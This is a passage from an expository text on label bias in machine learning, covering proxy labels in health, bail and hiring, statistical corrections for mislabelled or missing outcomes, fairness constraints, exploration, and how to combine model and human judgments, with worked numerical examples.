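There were reasons to use cost as the label. One aim of the programmes is to save money, and an actuarial society scored ten leading tools on how well they predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. Illness is also an imperfect label. The programmes should ideally enrol the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. In addition, a chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often, a count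 of recorded conditions may understate their illness, and the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one.

### A diagnosis as a stand-in for a disease

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) study diagnosis using the example of stroke. They used hospital records to predict which emergency patients would soon have one. An earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were, unsurprisingly, among the six strongest predictors. The other four were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis, none of which is an obvious cause of stroke.

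What these four have in common is that they identify people who go to the doctor. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it and makes the diagnosis. If false diagnoses are rare, then

P(recorded stroke | X) = P(stroke | X) × P(diagnosis | stroke, X)

Suppose one patient has a 2% risk of stroke and a 50% chance of being diagnosed after having one, and another has a 1.5% risk and a 90% chance. Their recorded risks are 1% and 1.35%, so the model ranks the second patient higher. If the hospital then gives high-scoring patients more tests, it will find more of their strokes and widen the gap in recorded risk in its next set of training data. The arithmetic is the same as for zero-filling, but here nobody chose to fill in the zeros. The hospital's data record undiagnosed strokes as no stroke, and nothing marks those entries as different from the rest.

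The features have the same weakness as the label. A medical record without a diabetes diagnosis may belong to a healthy person or to someone who has not seen a doctor for ten years. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that when both the features and the label contain such errors, a model can reproduce and even magnify existing medical mistakes.

### When to leave out a feature

When the label is a proxy, giving a model every available feature can be a mistake, though developers often do so on the theory that useless features do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that a developer should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the construct the label stands in for, or the reverse.

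Re-arrest, for example, is used as a stand-in for reoffending, but it also depends on where the police patrol. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, and the police catch one offence in two in the first person's neighbourhood but one in ten in the second's. The first person has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. The first is therefore less likely to offend again, but may well be more likely to be arrested again. A model that is given the neighbourhood as an input will learn to predict higher risk where policing is heavier, which is correct for re-arrest but not for reoffending.

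Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Past behaviour affects future behaviour, behaviour affects arrests, and the level of policing in the neighbourhood affects arrests, each with a strength of 0.4. They then vary the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. If there is no such link, the best linear predictions are

future arrests = 0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × policing

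future behaviour = 0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × policing

The rule is to leave policing out, because its signs are opposite. Adding it to a model trained on arrests reduces the typical error in predicting arrests from 0.97 to 0.91, but raises the typical error in predicting behaviour from 0.99 to 1.07. Assuming that everyone is average would give a smaller error, of 1. Policing is worth including if the neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on behaviour itself.

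The proof compares two predictions of the label. Let P₁ = E[Y | X] be the prediction without the extra feature W, and P₂ = E[Y | X, W] the prediction with it. Adding W changes the average squared error on the construct by

E[(P₂ − P₁)²] − 2 × E[Cov(P₂, Y* | X)]

The first term measures how much W moves the predictions, and it is never negative. The covariance in the second term measures whether W moves them toward the construct. If the covariance is zero or negative, it can't offset the first term, so the error must rise. When the label differs from the construct only by independent noise, the covariance is large enough that extra features generally help, as developers expect.

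Opposite signs are a sufficient reason to drop a feature, but a feature can also do harm when its effects on the label and the construct have the same sign. Suppose living in a certain area adds 10 points to the predicted label but only 4 points to the construct. Leaving the feature out underestimates the construct by 4 points, while including it overestimates the construct by 6. In the linear case, the formula implies that a feature increases the squared error whenever its effect on the construct is less than half its effect on the label.

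The developer can calculate the correlation with the label but usually not with the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real data on re-arrest for 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but they had to simulate reoffending. They did so under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime, and the data cannot show which of these is true. Adding the area to a model with only age and past arrests made it worse at predicting the simulated crimes if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

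In the health example, patients' health could be measured as well as their cost. Two models were trained to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Dropping features can thus partly make up for a bad label. Where a measure of health is available, though, a developer could train on it directly.

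### Past judgments as labels

Sometimes the label is a person's judgment, such as a manager's rating or a doctor's decision to order a test. A model trained to imitate a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple linear formula to each clinician's judgments. The average correlation with the actual diagnosis was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas that imitated them. Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in the selection of graduate students.

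The formula does better because it is consistent. A judge's rating, J, consists of a part that follows from the recorded features, which a formula can copy, and a remainder caused by mood, tiredness and anything else the formula leaves out. Let R be the correlation between the judge and the formula. If the remainder has nothing to do with the construct, then

corr(J, Y*) = R × corr(formula, Y*)

If a formula that imitates a judge correlates 0.8 with the judge's ratings (R = 0.8) and 0.5 with the construct, the judge correlates only 0.4 with the construct, provided the remainder of the ratings, which the formula doesn't reproduce, is unrelated to the construct. The formula loses this advantage if the remainder contains enough private information, Z. In this example, the judge matches the formula once the remainder correlates about 0.17 with the construct.

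A model trained to imitate many judges removes their inconsistency but keeps the errors they share. In Goldberg's data, a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, so the models that imitated the judges had closed only a small part of the gap between the judges and that formula. *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics* (Camerer, 2017) compares common faults in human prediction to the errors of badly built machine-learning models. Doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack show faults of this kind. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) reports that doctors test some patients who don't need it and fail to test others who do. They seem to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained on their decisions would learn to overweight chest pain too, and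 the same problem affects the human ratings used to train language models.

Inconsistency can be useful, however, because it can preserve overlap. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type 1 candidates pass with probability p₁ and Type 0 candidates with a lower probability, p₀, but the recruiter is biased towards Type 0. Random influences, such as the weather or a sports result, sometimes lead the recruiter to pick Type 1 instead, which happens with probability q, at most one half. The label records whether a candidate received an offer, which requires both an interview and a pass. A model trained on this label learns q × p₁ for Type 1 and (1 − q) × p₀ for Type 0, and always picks the type with the higher value.

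Suppose that Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 20%. If the recruiter picks Type 1 one time in ten, the model learns that Type 1 candidates get picked and pass 6% of the time, and Type 0 candidates 18%. It copies the recruiter's bias and always picks Type 0, so 20% of its candidates pass, compared with 24% of the recruiter's, which include an occasional Type 1. If the recruiter picks Type 1 four times in ten, the model learns rates of 24% for Type 1 and 12% for Type 0. It then always picks Type 1, so 60% of its candidates pass, compared with 36% of the recruiter's.

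The model starts to prefer Type 1 candidates once q exceeds p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is 25% in this case. If Type 1 candidates passed only 30% of the time, the threshold would be 40%, so a model needs less noise to correct a more harmful bias. Even above the threshold, the model underrates Type 1. With q at 40%, it learns that Type 1 candidates are twice as good as Type 0 when they are three times as good, and it would learn the correct ratio only from a recruiter who chose at random. Biased grading makes the problem worse, and if interviewers discounted the successes of Type 1 candidates by more than two-thirds, no amount of noise in the recruiter's choices would lead the model to prefer them.

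*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) reaches two conclusions that run against common practice. First, developers who look for a good fit to past data will tend to avoid the settings where a model could improve most on people, because a model fits best when it copies a consistent, biased recruiter. Second, experts may be poor sources of labels. If they are more consistent than other people but still biased, their decisions offer fewer accidental experiments to learn from. Both conclusions assume that the recruiter's inconsistency is noise and not a response to private information, such as an impressive cover letter.

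Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict which candidates would receive an offer, without correcting for how recruiters had selected them. For a random set of applicants, the model overrode the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Neither candidates nor interviewers knew about the experiment. Candidates whom only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom both the model and the recruiters selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

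The gains came from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. They were largest for applicants whom recruiters had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The model could help these applicants even if its scores were biased against them, because recruiters had been more biased. Passing an interview is close to the label the model was trained on, so the interview results alone would be weak evidence of quality. The productivity figures are more persuasive because they measure work after hiring. The experiment covered only one job at one company in one location. The same method could make things worse in a field where recruiters' biases were more uniform.

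### Choosing a better label

A study of knee pain by Pierson and others (2021) shows how much more a model can learn from a better label. Doctors grade the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays, but Black patients report more pain than White patients whose knees have the same grade. The additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading may miss damage that is visible in the X-ray. A model trained on radiologists' grades could not distinguish between these explanations, because it would learn to reproduce the grades and would miss any damage they miss.

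The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on data from 2,877 people and validated it on another 1,295. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and White patients, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Since the network's only input was the knee X-ray, much of the pain that the grades left unexplained seems to come from the knee. Severity helps determine who qualifies for a knee replacement. Among Black patients in severe pain, using the network's measure of severity would have doubled the share of knees that were eligible.

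Reported pain is also a proxy for damage to the joint, because people differ in how they feel and describe pain. But the network's only input is the X-ray. If two patients have identical knees and one reports more pain, the network cannot predict the difference, so that part of the error averages out. This argument would weaken if an X-ray also contained clues to a patient's race or income, since the network could then use them to predict pain that has nothing to do with the knee.

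Developers may be able to choose between labels before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a model can learn a label for each group of patients. The researchers applied it to total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race, about 3% of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. They used existing public data, so they did not test whether patients received better care. They also compared only labels that were already recorded, none of which measures how much a patient would gain from the programme.

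## Can biased labels be detected and corrected?

Detecting label bias requires information from outside the labeled dataset. The past cases that developers hold out for testing have the same kinds of labeling errors as the training cases. If 14% of the held-out cases have a positive label, every label could be correct, or the true rate could be 5%, as in the example of the careless clerk.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. Measurement turns the records into an estimate of the construct, and prediction forecasts that estimate from the features. Held-out cases test only the prediction step. The measurement step rests on an assumption even if the developer simply trains on the label, because doing so assumes that the label equals the construct (Y = Y*).

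Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline shows why biased labels are hard to detect. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018) tested a copy of the county's first tool on 14,417 investigated reports outside its training data. Among reports with the top score, 50% of those about Black children led to foster care, compared with 30% of those about White children. The tool therefore underestimated the chance of removal for Black children relative to White children. This doesn't show that it also underestimated the danger to them. Black children with that score may have been in more danger, or courts may have removed them more readily at the same level of danger. More data on removals would not show which explanation is right.

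### Checking the label

One way to check a label is to train a model on it and test the model against other outcomes that experts connect with the construct. Child welfare agencies may have records of confirmed allegations, new referrals and hospital stays as well as removals. If a model trained on removals also identifies children who later go to hospital with injuries, that is some evidence that removal reflects danger. The health-cost study made this kind of check when it tested a model trained on cost against patients' chronic conditions. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend checking that predictions do not track outcomes unrelated to the construct. For example, a stroke model's scores should not rise with sinus infections.

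The check assumes that the outcomes do not share an error. Suppose two labels each consist of illness and access to care in equal parts, and the two parts are unrelated. The labels would correlate perfectly with each other, but each would correlate only 0.71 with illness. A hospital record tests a removal label better than a second decision by the same agency would, because different people produce the record.

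The Oracle Test requires no data, only imagining a perfect forecast of the label and considering what problems would remain. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for foster care and still had several worries. Reporting and investigation differ by race, so removal may indicate danger more accurately in some groups than in others. Even a perfect forecast would not show whether help would prevent the removal. The test can expose a bad label before anyone builds a model, but it cannot measure the bias, and it finds only the problems that somebody thinks of.

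Sensitivity analysis calculates how large the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If courts remove only children who are in danger, bias would fully explain the gap between 50% and 30% if courts removed endangered Black children 1.67 times as often as equally endangered White children. Someone who believes the ratio is at most 1.2 should conclude that some of the gap reflects danger, since 50% divided by 1.2 is about 42%, which is still above 30%. The ratio can't be determined from the data, but people can at least debate a specific number.

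### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates of a yes-or-no label are known, a developer can undo their effect. Let a be the false positive rate, the chance that a truly negative case has a positive label. Let b be the false negative rate, the chance that a truly positive case has a negative label. The recorded rate combines the true positives that the label catches with the false alarms:

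P(Y=1 | X) = (1 − b) × P(Y*=1 | X) + a × (1 − P(Y*=1 | X))

Solving for the true rate gives

P(Y*=1 | X) = (P(Y=1 | X) − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose that 30% of a group of patients are ill, that 5% of the healthy patients are recorded as ill (a), and that 40% of the ill patients are recorded as healthy (b). The recorded rate of illness is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.05 × 70%, or 21.5%. Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b gives (21.5% − 5%) / 0.55, which is the true rate of 30%. The division also magnifies errors, so an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. As a + b approaches 100%, the divisor approaches zero and the label carries too little information for the correction to work.

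The same correction works during training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. In this example, the developer counts each recorded positive as 1.73 positives minus 0.73 negatives, and each recorded negative as 1.09 negatives minus 0.09 positives. Of 100 patients who are ill, 60 are labeled positive and 40 negative, and their weights add up to 100 positives and no negatives. On average, the model receives the same penalties as it would with true labels.

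A label's error rates can depend on the decision made about a person. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the health-cost data, treating high cost as a yes-or-no stand-in for medical need. The false positive rate was 37% and the false negative rate 39% among patients outside the care-management programme, compared with 64% and 13% among those enrolled. This is consistent with closer supervision leading to more spending. If 70% of a group of enrolled patients have high costs, correcting with the rates for enrolled patients gives an estimate that 26% have high needs. Correcting with the rates for the whole population, 37% and 38%, gives 132%, which is impossible.

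Guerdan and colleagues therefore correct the labels separately for each decision, and reweight the cases so that the people who received each decision represent everyone. This requires overlap, and no private information can affect both the decision and the outcome. They tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases, where they knew what would have happened to each person without the intervention. The table gives the share of cases that each model classified correctly. All the models allowed for the effect of the decision.

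| False positive and false negative rates | Label errors uncorrected | Corrected with estimated rates | Corrected with known rates | Trained on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 40% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 10% and 30% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| 20% and 20% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 30% and 10% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| 40% and 0% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

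With known error rates, the correction came within five points of training on true outcomes. It helped much less when the rates were estimated, and in two of the five settings it did worse than no correction. If 20% of positives and 20% of negatives are mislabeled, the recorded rate of positives is 20% plus 0.6 times the true rate, so it crosses 50% exactly where the true rate does. Yes-or-no predictions then need no correction, and attempting one only adds noise. Even with perfect labels, a model that ignored the effect of the decision was right in only about 61% of cases.

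Estimating the error rates takes two outside facts, which Guerdan and colleagues call anchors. If some patients are certain to be healthy, the lowest recorded rate in the data equals a. If others are certain to be ill, the highest recorded rate equals 1 − b. The true average for the whole population, perhaps from a survey, can replace either of these. The researchers tested the effect of a wrong anchor by adding label errors of a known size to data on 12,994 people from a health insurance lottery in Oregon. The highest risk of a new chronic condition in these data was about 85%, so nobody was certain to become ill. Corrections that assumed somebody was certain to become ill did poorly, while the correction that combined the population average with the lowest rate did well. In the example above, assuming that the highest risk is 100% rather than 85% would turn a true rate of 30% into 35%,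 and a developer could not see this mistake outside an experiment.

The method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. Suppose police catch half of reoffenders in one area and a tenth in another, and 5% of people in each area are re-arrested. If there are no false arrests, the true reoffending rates are 10% and 50%. Correcting both areas with the average false negative rate of 70% would give an estimate of 17% for each. Correcting each area separately would solve this, but it requires outside information about each area's error rate.

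### Using differences between decision-makers

When outcomes are missing because of a past decision, differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. For example, a lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge detained. If a court assigns judges at random, the judge can serve as an instrument, something that affects whether an outcome is recorded but has no other connection to the outcome. Researchers use such differences to compare judges with models, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses them to train a model.

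In the bail example, where the true rate is 26%, a strict judge releases only the 60% of defendants who are calm, and 6% of all the judge's defendants go on to reoffend. The other 40% are in jail. If none of them would have reoffended, the true rate is 6%, and if all of them would have, it is 46%. A lenient judge also releases half of the agitated, who reoffend 50% of the time. Of this judge's defendants, 16% reoffend and 20% are in jail, so the true rate lies between 16% and 36%. Random assignment gives both judges the same mix of people, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. The general rule is to take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit among all the judges:

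max over j of E[D × Y | X, J=j] ≤ P(Y=1 | X) ≤ min over j of E[D × Y + (1 − D) | X, J=j]

Here J is the judge, and D × Y is 1 for people who are released and reoffend. Chen and colleagues prove that these limits are the narrowest the data allow without further assumptions. Outside knowledge can narrow them. For example, if no kind of defendant reoffends more than 60% of the time, the upper limit falls from 36% to 28%.

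An exact answer is available under a stronger assumption:

P(Y=1 | X) = Cov(D × Y, J | X) / Cov(D, J | X)

With two judges, this is the difference in reoffending divided by the difference in releases. For the judges above, it is (16% − 6%) / (80% − 60%), or 50%, nearly twice the true rate. The estimate is too high because the formula measures the risk of the people whom only the lenient judge releases, all of whom are agitated. The formula is correct only if, among people with the same record, the judge's effect on a person's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. This would be true if the strict judge released 70% of calm and 30% of agitated defendants and the lenient judge released 90% and 50%. The chance of release would then differ by 20 points for both groups, and the formula would give the true rate, 26%. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many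 real settings.

A range for the probability of "yes" is often enough to train a model that answers yes or no. If the whole range lies below 50%, the answer is no. If it runs from 30% to 90%, "yes" has the smaller worst-case error, so the algorithm trains on that case as a "yes" with a low weight. If it runs from 20% to 80%, both answers have the same worst-case error, so the case gets no weight.

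The researchers tested this on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers with private information and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected. The method's advantage over training on the visible outcomes alone grew as the officers relied more on private information. The version based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because dividing one estimated quantity by another makes the formula unstable.

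The method fails if assignment is not random, for instance if a court sends its most dangerous defendants to a particular judge. It also cannot help with defendants whom every judge detains, because their re-arrest rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. And an instrument recovers only missing labels, so if re-arrest is a poor measure of reoffending, filling in the missing re-arrests does not correct that.

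### Untested patients counted as healthy

Zero-filled medical data, which record untested patients as negative, have a similar gap, but only those patients' labels are doubtful. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* uses this fact in an algorithm based on expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to the estimates. The algorithm is meant for cases where doctors test some groups more than others, which the paper calls disparate censorship.

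The developer first trains a disease model on tested patients only, and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test. The algorithm then repeats two steps. It keeps the results of tested patients and replaces the zeros of untested patients with the disease model's current estimates. It then retrains the disease model on these labels, with an extra penalty for high estimates among untested patients who were likely to get a test. For an untested patient with an estimated risk of 30%, considered alone, one repetition would lower the estimate to about 24% if the chance of a test was 80%, but only to about 29% if it was 20%. The adjustment therefore raises patients from undertested groups in the ranking relative to other untested patients.

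The algorithm assumes that the features contain everything that affects both testing and disease, and that group membership affects testing but has no further effect on the disease. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would also be correct, given enough data. The algorithm should do better than that model when data are limited and some kinds of patients are rarely tested.

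The paper's simulation supports this. It measures ranking with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a quarter of patients tested, and the healthier group tested twice as often, the median AUC across different patterns of disease was 0.657 for zero-filling, 0.787 for the algorithm and 0.815 for the model trained only on tested patients. The algorithm's median was slightly lower than the tested-only model's, but in the worst pattern the algorithm fell only to 0.768, while the tested-only model fell to 0.623.

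For sepsis, the researchers used the records of 5,301 hospital patients. About 90% of the patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true, then hid many of them to simulate biased testing policies. In the main comparison, the median AUC was 0.620 for the algorithm, 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. The algorithm came close to the model with complete labels, but even that model was weak. Two methods with somewhat lower AUCs had smaller accuracy gaps between Black and White patients. No method handled the bias well when the simulated policies tested very few patients. In real hospitals, the algorithm's main assumption would fail if doctors chose whom to test using information outside the records.

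### Fairness constraints as a repair

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2020) proves that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate if the labels are biased against one group. People usually defend such constraints on moral grounds and expect them to reduce accuracy. The paper's main result concerns Equal Opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of the positive cases in every group.

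Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, 1,500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, half have strong files. Of those with strong files, 90% would be good workers, as would 10% of the rest. The best rule is to accept everyone with a strong file. But a prejudiced reviewer has labeled 60% of the good workers in group B as bad. Of the 250 people in group B with strong files, 225 are good workers, but only 90 have a positive label. Accepting all 250 appears to cause 160 errors and rejecting them only 90, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in group B.

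Under Equal Opportunity, a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, including 675 people with strong files and positive labels. That would add 600 apparent errors in group A to avoid 70 in group B. The best model that satisfies the constraint therefore accepts the strong files in both groups, which is the correct rule.

The constraint works because the reviewer's errors are random among the good workers of group B. Those who keep a positive label are then a fair sample of all the good workers, so the share that a model accepts is correct even in biased data. The larger group also has to be big enough to outweigh the errors. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the chance that the best rule is wrong about a person, and ν the share of group B's good workers whom the reviewer marks as bad. For this kind of bias, recovery requires

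(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.6, which gives 0.53. If group B were 75% of applicants, the result would be −0.01, and the constrained model would reject everyone.

Similar constraints can fail where this one succeeds. Equalized Odds also requires equal false positive rates, and it rules out the correct model because good workers mislabelled as bad count as false positives when the model accepts them. Demographic Parity requires the model to accept the same share of each group. If half of group B's good workers are missing from the data, the correct model violates this requirement because it accepts a smaller share of the recorded group B than of group A.

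Reweighting group B's positive labels until both groups have the same share of positives can correct either missing or wrong labels, but not always both at once. Suppose group B has 300 good workers and 900 bad ones. If two-thirds of the bad workers are missing from the data and the reviewer mislabels half of the good ones, 150 positives and 450 negatives remain. The share of positives is still 25%, so if group A's share is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing.

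All of this assumes that the two groups are equally qualified and equally predictable. Blum and Stangl mention offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. For illness, the assumption is often false. If one group really is sicker, the theorem no longer guarantees that the constrained model is best, and biased labels cannot show whether the groups differ.

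### Collecting new outcomes

An organisation can replace some of these assumptions with data by changing whom it selects. Suppose the court in the bail example randomly releases 5% of the defendants whom its judge would detain. Of the 400 agitated defendants in that group, 20 go free and about 10 reoffend. Each of the 20 represents 20 people, so the 10 reoffenders stand for 200. Adding the 60 reoffenders among those the judge releases gives 260 in 1,000, the correct rate of 26%. The judge's private information does not bias this estimate, because the court knows the chance of release exactly. However, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points because it relies on only 20 extra outcomes. The releases also lead to about 10 additional offences, whose victims never agreed to the experiment.

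Without such exploration, a model's users may never discover its mistakes. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that insurers that investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud can fail to learn the true pattern, however many claims they investigate. The paper proposes a randomised strategy that still gives priority to suspicious claims but sometimes checks others. This would also help the lender that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, which keeps rejecting 90% of its good customers. If it accepted one rejected applicant in a hundred at random and gave each a weight of 100, it would see that they all repay.

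Exploration can favor cases where the model is uncertain, instead of choosing purely at random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and compares its recruiters with two algorithms that update as new outcomes arrive. One selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted chance. An applicant with a predicted chance of 8%, give or take 6 points, would therefore rank above one with 10%, give or take 2.

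| Who selects for interview | Interviewed applicants who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewed applicants who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration lowered hiring yield by five points compared with the ordinary algorithm, but the exploring algorithm still did far better than the recruiters. It selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews because the company had less experience with people like them and the algorithm's predictions about them were less certain. Li and colleagues also found that exploration helped the algorithm learn about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time.

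The company did not use either algorithm. The researchers had 88,666 past applications but knew the interview results only of applicants whom recruiters had selected, so they estimated each algorithm's hiring rate by reweighting those results. This assumes that recruiters had no important private information, which is plausible because they saw only the applications. The data also support this assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and those chosen by stricter recruiters did no better in interviews. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also chosen, so the study could not show everything that real exploration would have revealed.

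Exploration also doesn't correct bias in the label itself. Here the label is whether an applicant is hired, which depends on the company's interviewers and on whether the applicant accepts the offer. If interviewers underrate a group, interviewing more of its members will produce more labels with the same bias. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for a small number of hired workers, and both algorithms' scores were more closely related to these outcomes than were scores from a model of the recruiters' choices. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since managers' ratings can also be biased.

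To correct a proxy label, an organisation needs an audit sample, a random set of cases in which it measures the construct more carefully. A hospital could examine 1,000 patients thoroughly and compare the results with their records, which would replace the anchors with measured error rates. This is expensive when the condition is rare. If 5% of the patients are ill, the audit contains only about 50 ill patients, and an estimated false negative rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. Estimating separate rates for each group or decision requires several times as many examinations.

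The burden of examination also varies. An additional interview takes some staff time and gives the applicant a chance, whereas a random child-welfare investigation intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong. For some constructs, such as reoffending, no examination would be thorough enough. A court can follow everyone it releases and still miss offences that nobody reports, although crime surveys may supply a population average as a reference point.

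## How much weight should a model trained on biased labels get against a person's judgment?

Corrections and audits rarely remove all the bias from a label, so an organisation that uses a model alongside a person still has to decide how much each judgment should count. In principle, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

E[Y* | model, person]

which is the average of the construct among cases with the same two judgments. A hospital with enough accurately measured cases could look up all the patients for whom the model estimated a 20% risk and the doctor 60%, and use the share who turned out to be ill.

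Few organisations have that much data, so a weighted average is the usual shortcut, with a weight of m for the model and 1 − m for the person. Suppose both judgments are right on average and their errors are independent. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the variance of the errors, V:

m = V(person) / (V(model) + V(person))

For example, a model and a doctor both estimate how much care patients need, with error variances of 1 and 2. The model gets a weight of 2/3 and the doctor gets 1/3. The combined estimate has an average squared error of (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 ≈ 0.67, compared with 1 for the model alone.

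Averaging a person's estimate with a model's suits quantities but can be badly wrong for probabilities. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, using independent evidence. A flag from either one, considered alone, raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%, but averaging the two separate estimates would still give 6.5%.

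The weights also change if the errors are related. If c is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight becomes

m = (V(person) − c) / (V(model) + V(person) − 2c)

In the hospital example, a covariance of 0.5 raises the model's weight to 0.75, and a covariance of 1 raises it to 1. The covariance is 1 if the doctor's judgment is just the model's estimate with extra noise. Such a doctor should get no weight, because the judgment adds no information that the model lacks. A far less accurate doctor, with an error variance of 10, should still get a weight of 9% if the errors are independent, because that doctor's judgment does add information.

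### Testing whether a person adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a statistical test for whether a person's decisions draw on information missing from the recorded features. If the decisions depend only on those features and on noise, they have no relation to the outcome among cases with identical features. The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same features and swaps the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. It repeats this many times and compares the errors in the real and shuffled decisions. If the real decisions are almost always more accurate, the person probably knew something that the features leave out.

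The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about a patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, to rate the danger. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. The doctors' decisions about whom to admit were right for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%, but it would have missed about a quarter of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed only about 1%.

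The doctors nevertheless had information the score lacks. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Doctors can ask, for instance, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which is not part of the score. A hospital that compared only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add.

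However, the test measures information about the label, so a decision that affects the label can pass even if it reflects no knowledge of the case. Suppose hotline workers chose which calls to investigate by tossing a coin, and the records counted every uninvestigated child as not removed from home. All removals would then follow a decision to investigate, so the coin tosses would predict removal and the test would wrongly indicate expertise. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the hospitals they studied, a specialist usually decided on treatment after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient, and readmissions revealed some mistaken discharges. Both facts reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

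A later method uses the added information to improve predictions. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, divide cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than the group's average. Within each group, they fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. Compared with any model of the chosen type, this reduces the average squared error in a group by at least

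4 × Cov(Y, person's judgment)²

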